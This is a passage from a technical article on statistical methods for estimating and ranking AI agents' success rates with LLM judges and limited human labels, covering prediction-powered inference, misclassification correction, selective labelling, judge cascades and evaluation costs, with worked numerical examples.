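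Nearly nine tenths of that variance comes from the 100 labelled runs, so having the judge grade a million runs instead of 1,000 would only reduce the standard error to 0.041. A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. If it wrongly passed 15 of the 100 runs and wrongly failed another 15, Var(Y − f) would be 0.30, compared with 0.24 for Var(Y).

### Choosing how much weight the judge gets

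The tuned form of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = (mean of Y over the n runs) + λ × (mean of f over the N runs − mean of f over the n runs)

With λ = 0 the estimate is the average of the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the plain method's estimate. The judge passed 72% of the labelled runs but 70% of the larger set, which suggests the labelled runs went slightly better than usual by chance. So the estimate should be a little below 60%, by an amount that depends on λ.

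Any fixed λ gives an estimate that is right on average, so the evaluator can choose the one with the smallest variance. The variance is

Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n + λ² Var(f)(1/n + 1/N)

Setting its slope with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f)(1 + n/N)]

People and the judge passed the same 57% of the labelled runs. If their verdicts were independent, they would have both passed 0.60 × 0.72 = 43.2%. The covariance is the difference, 0.138. On the same runs, Var(f) is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, so λ = 0.138 / (0.2016 × 1.1) ≈ 0.62. The estimate is 0.60 + 0.62 × (0.70 − 0.72) ≈ 0.588, with a standard error of 0.039.

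The table of verdicts gives the same estimate. People passed 57 of the 72 runs that the judge passed (79%) and 3 of the 28 that it failed (11%). Over all 1,100 runs, the judge passed 772 and failed 328. Counting each pass as 0.79 of a success and each fail as 0.11 gives 0.588. This version also works for a judge that rates runs from 1 to 5, since the evaluator can replace each rating with the average human verdict on runs that received it. In simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), this gave narrower intervals than a single weight when human scores did not rise in a straight line with the judge's ratings.

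An evaluator using only human labels would need about 156 of them to get a standard error of 0.039. The 1,000 judge verdicts therefore add as much precision as 56 extra human labels, far less than 1,000 human labels would add. This is still useful, since at 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory it saves about 19 hours of annotation.

In general, the tuned method multiplies the number of labels by

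1 / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the automatic verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.39, and with unlimited judge verdicts the 100 labels would do the work of 165. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4, which gives a gain of about 1.5 times. The lower end of its simulated gains at that level was 1.36.

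These formulas are less reliable with very few labels, because λ is estimated from those labels. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, simulated small audits using real verdicts on web agents. The 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94.1% with 80. The formulas also treat runs as independent. If the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formulas give, and the evaluator should calculate it by resampling whole tasks.

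### Working back from the judge's error rates

The misclassification correction uses two rates from the labelled runs. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that the judge passes, here 57/60 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails, here 25/40 = 0.625. If the true success rate is θ, the judge passes a share p of all runs, made up of recognized successes and false passes:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

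Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With p = 0.70, the formula gives 0.325 / 0.575 ≈ 0.565. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies any error in the numerator. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the judge's pass rate changes the estimate by 1.7 points. If J were 0.1, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points.

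The error rates are uncertain too, and the specificity here was estimated from only 40 runs. If the judge had caught 22 of the 40 failures instead of 25, the estimate would have been 0.50 instead of 0.565. The estimate can even be negative, which is impossible for a success rate, if the judge's pass rate is below its false-pass rate. For example, if the judge passed 35% of the 1,000 runs and its false-pass rate was 37.5%, the estimated success rate would be −4%.

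| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Labels that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.600 | 0.049 | 100 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 0.580 | 0.043 | 129 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.588 | 0.039 | 156 |
| Misclassification correction | 0.565 | 0.067 | 53 |

The corrected estimate has a larger standard error than an estimate from the labels alone, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. This happens because the formula uses the labelled runs only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the 60% pass rate that people gave those runs.

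### How the two methods compare

Chen and colleagues prove that this ordering holds generally. If the judge's error rates are the same in both sets and there is plenty of data, the plain prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the misclassification correction for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. The tuned estimate is at least as precise as the plain one. They also show that fitting the success rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood, which does use the human pass rate, matches the tuned method. The weakness is therefore in the 1978 formula, not in modelling a judge's error rates.

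In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the difference was largest for weak judges. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, intervals from the misclassification correction were about ten times as wide as tuned ones. They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using a tenth of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Tuned 90% intervals for the win rate had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. Those from the misclassification correction averaged 0.76 to 0.96, which is wide enough to give almost no information. Uncorrected judge verdicts did worse still, because for some pairs their intervals never contained the true win rate.

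It is less clear that the judges helped. A tenth of the votes was 41 to 49 per pair, and by the usual formula, that many votes without a judge would give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges had a J of 0.14 to 0.46, so they could not have reduced the number of human votes needed by much.

Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains why the tuned method works better with a weak judge. As J falls towards zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the average of the human labels. The misclassification correction instead multiplies the judge's pass rate by 1/J, which grows without limit.

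Fiedler compared two models on exam questions, with separate labels for each model and the same number of labels for both methods. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results in percentage points were:

| Subject | True difference | Misclassification correction (95% interval) | Tuned (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

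The tuned method was clearly better in mathematics. In biology it got the direction of the difference right, but its interval did not contain the true value. The judge's J was only 0.09 for one model, so the estimate for that model relied almost entirely on its labelled questions. If those questions happened to be unusually easy for the model, the judge's verdicts could not have corrected the error. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J with every corrected score, and making weaker claims when J is low.

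A company may want to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, rather than estimate the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test converts the limit into the rate at which the judge would fail runs if the model's failure rate equalled the limit, then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

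Suppose the agent in the example can be approved for service only if its failure rate is below 50%, with at most a 5% risk of approving an agent that doesn't meet this limit. If the true failure rate were 50%, the judge would mark 0.05 + 0.575 × 0.5 ≈ 33.8% of runs as failures. It marked 30%, but allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold for approval to 26.6%, so the agent is not approved. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be 31.3% and the agent would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the oracle gap. The 100 human labels alone would have been enough to approve the agent, since 40 or fewer failures would occur less than 3% of the time if the true rate were 50%.

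Feng and colleagues accept lower statistical power than prediction-powered tests have, because their test shows how the judge errs. This helps an evaluator choose or repair a judge, but the evaluator can calculate the error rates from the same labels and still use the tuned method for the estimate.

### When the labelled runs differ from the rest

All of these results assume that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs the evaluator cares about. If they are not, the two methods fail in different ways.

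Suppose that the 1,000 unlabelled runs are harder and only 30% of them succeed, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before. The judge then passes 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.375 × 0.7 ≈ 54.8% of them. The misclassification correction recovers the true 30%. The plain prediction-powered estimate is 43% and the tuned one is 49%, because both assume that the judge's average error has stayed the same, but that error changes with the mix of successful and failed runs. The misclassification correction is therefore the right choice when the labels come from an earlier batch with a different success rate and there is good evidence that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

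Neither method works if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled and unlabelled runs. For example, annotators may have labelled mostly short runs, and failures in long runs may be harder for the judge to spot. If specificity is 0.625 on the labelled runs but 0.50 on the others, a pass rate of 70% means a true success rate of 44%, but the three corrected estimates are still between 56% and 59%. Their standard errors don't account for this bias.

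Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting bias of the misclassification correction for large samples:

bias = [θ × (s − s₀) + (1 − θ) × (t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Here s and t are the sensitivity and specificity on the unlabelled runs, and s₀ and t₀ are the same quantities on the labelled runs. In the example, the bias is 0.556 × 0.125 / 0.575 ≈ 0.12, which is the 12-point gap between 56.5% and 44.4%. A low J magnifies this bias, as it does random error.

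Differences this large seem to occur with agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, the set of web-agent runs with expert labels. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long runs differ from short ones in other ways. Error rates can also differ between agents, which matters most for rankings.

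One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each kind of run. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted runs into 48 kinds by length, task type and number of tool calls. With 600 existing labels, only 21% of the new runs belonged to a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures, and the estimated success rate was off by 18.8 points on average. With 4,800 labels, it was still off by 7.7 points.

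Labelling a random 12% of the new runs and applying a prediction-powered correction reduced the average error to about two points. The number of new runs isn't stated, so the costs can't be compared. Whatever the cost, random sampling means that nobody has to guess which features of a run affect the judge. An evaluator can also label some kinds of run more often than others, as long as the sampling probabilities are known and the estimate weights each label accordingly.

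A random sample does not protect against mistakes in the labels. Both methods estimate the share of runs that people would mark as passing, and in AgentRewardBench two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the runs they both labelled.

### When only bounds on the errors are known

If nobody has labelled any of the current runs, past audits can still give a rough idea of the judge's error rates. Suppose sensitivity is between 0.93 and 0.97 and the false-pass rate is between 0.30 and 0.40. For a judge pass rate of 70%, the misclassification formula applied to each combination of these extremes gives a true success rate between 53% and 63%, before allowing for random error. This range does not indicate which value is most likely, and it is only as trustworthy as the bounds on the error rates.

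*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, is similarly cautious about doubtful error rates. A program confirms some violations, and a judge that tends to flag too much reviews other runs. Suppose the program confirms violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 30% of the rest, giving an uncorrected violation rate of 37%. If the judge's sensitivity to violations is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8, the misclassification correction lowers the rate to 23%. *ScopeBench* presents the confirmed rate and the uncorrected total as its main results and the corrected figure only as a sensitivity analysis, because the judge's error rates come from a pilot audit.

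The success rate can also be bounded when some kinds of run have no labels. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, successes among runs of the labelled kinds make up 44.5% of all runs, and another 20% of runs are of an unlabelled kind. The success rate must be between 44.5%, if all the unlabelled runs failed, and 64.5%, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge was as accurate on the unlabelled kind as on short runs gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the lower bound.

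Human labels are still needed when there are several judges, because real judges tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge were better than chance and their errors were independent once the true outcome is known, we could recover the success rate from how often three judges agree. In a simulation with shared errors, Ameur and colleagues got 50.2% from this method when the truth was 52.5%. Allowing for the right amount of dependence turned the estimate into a range from 41% to 60%, almost as wide as the 95% interval from 100 human labels. The judges' verdicts aren't enough to determine how much dependence to allow for. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) likewise gets its bounds from validation against outside labels.

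Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use bounds to steady an estimate when there are few labels. Their method has two steps:

1. From the labelled runs, calculate a 75% interval for each of the judge's two error rates.
2. Find the success rate and error rates that make all the observed verdicts most probable, keeping the error rates inside those intervals.

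In the worked example, the intervals are about 0.90 to 0.97 for sensitivity and 0.30 to 0.47 for the false-pass rate. The unconstrained best fit has a sensitivity of 0.946 and a false-pass rate of 0.354. Both are inside the intervals, so applying the bounds leaves the estimate at 0.588. The bounds change the estimate only when random error would push the fit outside them, which is more likely with a small labelled set. They introduce some bias when the intervals are wrong.

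Shen and colleagues report mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of other methods that treat all runs alike. A version that fits runs separately by the judge's confidence had up to 30% less error than the strongest alternative. These best-case reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels. The small gain from the bounds alone makes sense, since they come from the same labels as the estimate and add no new evidence about the judge.

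### The limit of twice the data

Prediction-powered inference made 100 labels do the work of 156. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how large such a gain could ever be. The paper's subtitle gives the answer as "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", but the proof has conditions:

- The human and automatic verdicts are both binary, such as pass or fail.
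- The labelled runs and the additional judged runs are independent random samples from the same source.
- The estimate is right on average and uses only the two sets of verdicts, with no information about individual tasks.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the agent's runs, but on no larger a share than the agent's own success rate.

Under the first three conditions, no method beats the tuned one, so the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). The fourth condition implies that ρ² is at most 0.5, which limits the gain to a factor of two no matter how many runs the judge grades.

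The fourth condition means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the agent. If an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 runs, and a judge catches all ten failures but also marks ten good runs as failures, the judge is right 90% of the time. However, only half of the runs it marks as failures are real failures, and the gain is at most 1.8. Most judges with that many errors do worse. For example, a judge that passes 90% of the good runs and 60% of the failures agrees with people 85% of the time but gives a gain of only 1.08.

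High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that passed 90% of this agent's runs at random would agree with people on 82% of them but save no labels. The judge in the worked example has the same agreement rate and gives a gain of up to 1.65.

The theorem doesn't apply to that example, because the judge's 82% agreement is higher than the agent's 60% success rate. Dorner and colleagues give a more general version for judges that make fewer mistakes than the agent. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the agent (ε ≤ 1), the limit is 2/ε. Here the judge is wrong on 18 runs and the agent fails 40, so ε is 0.45 and the limit is about 4.4. The actual gain is much lower because this judge's verdicts correlate only moderately with people's. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the gain could reach about 5.

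Whether the limit applies to agents depends on how hard their work is to check. Dorner and colleagues had in mind tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do. Opening a database to confirm a refund is often easier than handling the customer's request, so a judge with access to the database could well be right more often than the agent succeeds. Exceeding the agent's success rate becomes harder as agents improve. If an agent succeeds on 95% of its runs, the judge has to be right on more than 95% of them for the limit not to apply.

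Relaxing the theorem's other conditions may also save labels. A judge that gives probabilities instead of a plain pass or fail can save more, although Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered estimates from such scores. Sampling different kinds of run separately may help somewhat. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that accept a little bias, such as the one by Shen and colleagues.

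In practice, gains above two have been rare. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain from binary verdicts on exam questions and chat answers, using models from 2024 and earlier. This maximum exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. For web agents, Li found a median correlation of 0.62 between automatic and expert verdicts, almost the same as in the worked example, and the possible gain averaged 1.64.

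The savings are usually smaller when the aim is to compare two agents on the same tasks. Both tend to succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones, so the judge has to get the few tasks on which they differ right. If the judge has the same error rates for both agents, and their results and the judge's errors are equally variable, Li shows that

gain for the difference − 1 = (gain for one agent − 1) × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e)

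where r is the correlation between the two agents' results on a task and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. With r = 0.5 and r_e = 0.2, a gain of 1.65 for one agent becomes 1.41 for the difference.

On the web-agent data, the average possible gain for differences was 1.30. With 80 labelled tasks, the interval for a difference was 0.158 wide using labels alone, 0.138 with the tuned prediction-powered method and 0.176 with the plain one, which was therefore worse than using no judge. On SWE-bench Verified, a judge narrowed the interval by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks, as much as about nine more labels would.

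## Deciding which runs and labels to pay for

A judge may be worth only a handful of extra human labels, as on SWE-bench Verified, so it isn't always the best way to spend money. An evaluator pays to run the agent, run the judge and ask people for labels. Where to save depends on which of these takes up most of the budget.

### The three prices

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from Princeton's HAL project, reports 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Testing one agent cost about $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, where the researchers skipped Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Cost also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that manages a model's prompts, tools and retries. Two combinations of model and scaffold cost $171 and $1,577 on Online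 Mind2Web, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

The same project's logs contain about 115,000 tokens per run, which would cost about 14 cents for a judge to read at GPT-5's input price at the time. This estimate is probably too high, since agents resend earlier messages with every call and a judge needs to read them only once. *AgentHER* (2026), which uses judges to turn old runs into training data, reports a cost of under $3 for 3,000 trajectories, even with a second judge.

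People are the most expensive per verdict. At 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory and an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a label costs $10. Computer-use runs can cost much more, because a grader may have to check hundreds of steps against tens of subgoals, as in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026). With these prices, an evaluation of 1,000 runs with 100 human labels would cost $2,980:

| Item | Number | Price each | Total |
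|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000 | $1.84 | $1,840 |
| Judge verdicts | 1,000 | $0.14 | $140 |
| Human labels | 100 | $10.00 | $1,000 |

A judge at a tenth of the price would save $126, or 4%. Halving the number of runs would save $990, or a third.

Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which replacing human graders with an agent judge cut grading time from 86 hours to 2. Having people grade all 1,000 runs in the example would cost $10,000, so even an expensive judge would save most of the budget. The judge's price starts to matter when it has to operate the software itself, which can take as many model calls as the original run. If the runs already exist, as they do for a company that reviews its own customer conversations, nearly all of the remaining cost is human time.

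### Running fewer tasks

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing a subset of tasks, using published results from ten agent benchmarks. In one case, an estimate of GPT 5.2 Codex's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 100 of the 500 tasks was off by 0.8 percentage points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. Choosing 100 tasks at random would have cost about $45 on average, so the saving came from running fewer tasks, and how they were chosen affected only the accuracy.

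The method in this case, category partition, sorts tasks into groups by features such as the code repository and the length of the description, then takes one task from each group in turn. Over 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, its median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample. But on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for a random sample. Category partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, so it is a reasonable choice if the evaluator can check it against old results. A random sample is safer for a new benchmark because the evaluator can calculate its margin of error.

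Ranking agents calls for different tasks from estimating their success rates. A task that nearly every agent passes does little to separate them. In item response theory, a statistical theory of exams, the information from a task is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the agent passes it. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and only 0.05 when p is 95%. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, therefore keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. On seven benchmarks, this removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. For the six with cost data, it would reduce the typical price of testing one agent from about $723 to $276.

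The order of the agents changed little. On Online Mind2Web, the rank correlation between the subset and the full benchmark averaged 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.81, and the worst reached only 0.54. On Terminal-Bench, however, random subsets did just as well (0.98). *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses a subset of 40 tasks that needs 17% of the runs of a full evaluation and gives nearly the same order (Kendall's tau 0.94), but almost any subset balanced across the same skills keeps most of the order too.

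A subset of tasks that ranks agents well can still give poor estimates of their success rates. An agent that solves 73% of all tasks will probably solve a smaller share of those that half of its competitors failed. Asgari and colleagues tested a version of the mid-range rule on SWE-bench Verified, and its median error was 12.6 points. Choosing the tasks that a language model rated hardest gave median errors from 6.6 to 25.8 points, depending on the method. This approach is useful for debugging, though, because the best of these methods found failures in 53.0% of the tasks it selected, compared with 27.4% for random sampling.

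Ndzomga uses a regression to predict full scores from subset results, but its accuracy depends on new agents resembling old ones. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the regression explained 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time. When the left-out agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, it explained only 65%. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which chooses computer-use tasks so that the agents' scores on the subset are distributed like their full scores, also tests its method on agents left out of the selection. Such tests are necessary, but the left-out agents still resemble the other agents much more than next year's agents will.

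A subset also becomes less useful as agents improve. If earlier agents solved half of the chosen tasks and a new generation solves 95%, nearly all of those tasks no longer distinguish between good agents, and the harder tasks that could do so were left out. Ndzomga recommends a full run after any large jump in capability. Choosing a subset also requires full runs of five to ten agents, and closer to 15 for the choice to be stable, so a team that expects to test only a few agents won't recover the cost.

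A subset of benchmark items can also be used to predict human preference rather than the full benchmark score. Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tried this with voice assistants in *Putting HUMANS first*. They had 776 people each hold a ten-minute conversation with one of seven models and rate their satisfaction. Scores on the full benchmark of about 16,000 items correlated with the average ratings at 0.85. The correlation was imperfect partly because the benchmark did not emphasize some qualities that mattered to users. Dissatisfied users mostly complained of robotic speech, stilted conversation and long-winded answers. The researchers then fitted weights to a subset of 100 items to predict satisfaction, which raised the correlation to 0.978.

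This last figure is much too optimistic. For each test, Gan and colleagues fitted the weights on six models and then calculated the correlation over all seven, including those six, which they acknowledge inflates the values. They also report that weighted subsets of more than ten items beat unweighted scores on the left-out models alone, which is better evidence that the method helps. But seven models are too few to show how much it helps, and an agent that annoys users in a new way could easily score too high.

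### Labelling where the judge is likely to be wrong

Once the runs exist, the evaluator has to decide which of them people should label. A label on a run that the judge almost certainly graded correctly adds little. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best rule for estimating an average. Let H be the human verdict on run x and G the judge's. The chance that a person labels the run should be

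π(x) = γ × √u(x), up to a maximum of 1

where u(x) is the expected squared error, E[(H − G)² | x], and γ is a constant that depends on the budget. If the judge's verdict is a well-calibrated probability of success g, then u(x) is g(1 − g), which is largest at 50%.

The labelled runs are then no longer typical, so the evaluator has to reweight them. Each run contributes

G + (H − G) × ξ / π(x)

where ξ is 1 if a person labelled the run and 0 if not. The estimate is the average of these contributions over all runs. It is a form of prediction-powered inference in which each correction counts more if the run was unlikely to get a label. A run with a 30% chance of a label counts 1/0.3 = 3.33 times when it gets one, so on average its correction counts exactly once.

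Suppose a judge has graded 1,000 runs as pass or fail. It is wrong on 4% of the 800 runs it was confident about and 36% of the 200 it was unsure about. The square roots of these error rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so a run the judge was unsure about should be three times as likely to get a label. With a budget of 140 labels, the chance of getting one is 10% for runs in the confident group and 30% for runs in the unsure group, which gives about 80 and 60 labels respectively.

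These labels would show the judge to be wrong on about 25 of the 140 runs, or 18%, although it is wrong on only 10.4% of all runs. The reweighting removes this distortion. If the agent truly succeeds on 70% of its tasks, the standard errors are:

- 3.9 points from 140 human labels without the judge;
- 2.9 points from the judge and 140 labels placed at random;
- 2.6 points from the judge and 140 labels placed by the rule.

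Random placement would need about 186 labels to match the rule, so the rule saves 46 labels, or about 15 hours at 20 minutes each.

The prices determine how many runs to label. If every run has the same chance p of getting a label, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best value is

p = √[(c / h) × M / (V − M)]

where c is the price of a judged run without a human label, h is the price of a label, M is the judge's mean squared error and V is the variance of the human verdicts. In the example, M is 0.104 and V is 0.21. If the runs already exist, c is just the judge's 14 cents and h is $10, so people should label about 12% of the runs. If each run first costs $1.84, c is $1.98 and the share rises to 44%. Expensive runs are therefore a reason to label more of them, since another unlabelled run is no longer cheap. When the formula gives a value above 1, the judge is too inaccurate for its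 price and people should label everything.

The measured savings are encouraging but came mostly from an artificial test. On Chatbot Arena comparisons of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, the selective rule reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. The expensive rater was a majority vote of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate it. In a test with real human labels, on whether a document supported an answer, selective labelling was only slightly better than labelling a fixed share at random, and the judge's stated uncertainty poorly predicted its errors.

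That problem may well be worse with agents. A judge that passes runs because they end politely will be confident about the false passes that people most need to see. If such a run has a 1% chance of being labelled, each rare error found counts 100 times and can throw off the whole estimate. Setting a minimum chance for every run is sensible, even though it gives up some of the saving. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried labelling all of the first 200 examples to estimate the judge's error, which suits an evaluator who has no data from a similar task.

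### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge or a person

Selective labelling improves the estimate of an average but leaves most of the judge's individual verdicts unchanged. A company that wants to find and reverse wrongly approved refunds needs a reliable verdict on each refund. It can let a cheap judge decide the clear cases and pass the rest on.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold for a clear case with about 500 human-labelled comparisons. The evaluator first chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure then has four steps:

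1. Start with a very strict threshold, at which the judge decides only the comparisons it is most confident about.
2. Count how often it disagrees with people on those comparisons, and calculate an upper confidence limit for its true rate of disagreement.
3. If the limit is no higher than 15%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

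For example, at a threshold of 0.9 the judge might decide 200 of the comparisons and disagree with people on 20. The observed disagreement rate is 10% and its upper limit is about 13%, so this threshold passes. At 0.8 the judge might decide 300 and disagree on 39. The observed rate of 13% would pass on its own, but its upper limit is about 16%, so the threshold stays at 0.9. The upper limit matters because it allows for chance. When Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4's threshold by the observed rate alone, it met an 85% target in only 54% of repeated trials on Chatbot Arena.

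The full method uses a cascade of judges, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral 7B judges each comparison first. If its confidence is too low, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. The method measures confidence by running each judge up to five times with different human-labelled examples in the prompt and averaging the probabilities. With the 85% target, the cascade decided 63.2% of Chatbot Arena comparisons and met the target in 91.0% of trials. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the decisions.

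Voting five times was poor value. It cost 2.85 times as much as getting one GPT-4 verdict on every comparison, while voting once cost 0.66 times as much and still decided 60.9% of the comparisons.

The guarantee is that there is at least a 90% chance that the procedure has picked a threshold at which the judges agree with people on at least 85% of the comparisons they decide. The 85% applies to those comparisons overall, not to each kind of comparison, and the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by setting thresholds on some chat models and applying them to others, and the guarantee held. Changing the agent could be a larger shift than changing the chat model, because judges' error rates can vary greatly with the length of a run.

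The guarantee also doesn't make an average trustworthy. If the judges decide 63.2% of cases, disagree with people on 15% of those, and always err towards passing, the overall success rate will be 9.5 points too high. Leaving out the undecided cases would add another bias, because they aren't typical. People agreed with the majority 90.2% of the time on comparisons the judges decided and 81.5% of the time on those they didn't.

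The 500 labels are a large fixed cost. If an evaluator has 1,000 new cases and people grade the 368 that the judges leave undecided, people provide 868 labels in total, only 132 fewer than if they graded every new case. With 10,000 new cases and the same share undecided, they provide 4,180 labels, which saves more than half.

### Choosing which models to compare

Platforms that rank models by votes face a similar choice, since a vote between two closely matched models settles more than another win for the leader over the weakest. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, published in November, present a method called PP-Rank for this situation. In their main experiment, each round went as follows:

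1. A prompt arrived.
2. With a probability of 10%, the program picked a pair at random from all ten models. Otherwise, it picked a pair from the five models with the highest current scores.
3. It recorded the vote, together with the probability π with which it had picked that pair.

Ordinary confidence intervals fail on such data, partly because each choice of pair depends on earlier votes. They also fail because the Bradley–Terry model never fits people's preferences exactly. Its estimated strengths are a compromise between pairs, and pairs with more votes have more influence. Suppose that model a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the three models tie. If nearly all the votes are between a and b, the fit ranks a first, c second and b last, and collecting more votes in the same proportions only narrows the intervals around these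 wrong estimates.

PP-Rank therefore divides each vote's influence by π. It also uses a judge's predictions for prompts on which nobody has voted. If p is the model's current estimate that the first competitor wins, y is the human vote and f is the judge's prediction, each human vote contributes

[(y − p) − λ(f − p)] / π

to the fit. The judge's predictions on the other prompts contribute λ(f − p) for every pair, and the program finds the strengths at which the averages of the two parts cancel out. The weight λ works as in tuned prediction-powered inference.

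In the experiment, a reward model simulated 10,000 votes. Sargent and colleagues checked 90% intervals for all 45 differences between models and reported the lowest coverage, meaning the smallest share of trials in which an interval contained the true value. The lowest coverage was 88% with PP-Rank, 40% with votes alone and no reweighting, and 0% with standard prediction-powered inference. PP-Rank's intervals were also 19% narrower than those from reweighted votes alone, which would need about 50% more votes to match them.

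Choosing pairs adaptively also helped. In a separate test, human votes on random pairs correctly identified the best model in 38% of trials. Adaptive pairs raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

A good judge can also let a platform run expensive models less often. In a simulation with four models, Sargent and colleagues favoured the cheapest pair and kept only as many random comparisons as they needed for the same precision. This cut the cost of running the models by 52.6% with a perfect judge, 14.3% with one halfway between perfect and useless, and 0.2% with a useless one. The most expensive model cost about 570 times as much per token as the cheapest, so the savings would be smaller among similarly priced models. Some random comparisons are still necessary. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of picking a pair falls to zero, estimates of its win rate from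 human votes no longer converge at the usual rate, however good the judge is.

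## How far the resulting rankings can be trusted

Most people who read an evaluation want to know which agent is better, and that depends on the average of the judge's verdicts for each agent. A judge that is often wrong about individual runs can still rank agents correctly if it makes the same mistakes about all of them. Even a judge that is usually right can rank them incorrectly if its mistakes favor some agents over others.

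### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose agent A actually succeeds on 60% of its tasks and agent B on 58%. A weak judge passes 60% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones, whichever agent produced them. The judge is right only 60% of the time, but its expected scores, 52.0% for A and 51.6% for B, still rank the agents correctly. However, the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.4, so an evaluator would need about 120,000 runs of each agent before a 95% interval for the difference excluded a tie.

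A second judge is much better and passes 95% of good runs by either agent. But B's closing messages are more convincing, so this judge passes 30% of B's failures and only 20% of A's:

- A scores 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 65.0%.
- B scores 0.95 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.42 = 67.7%.

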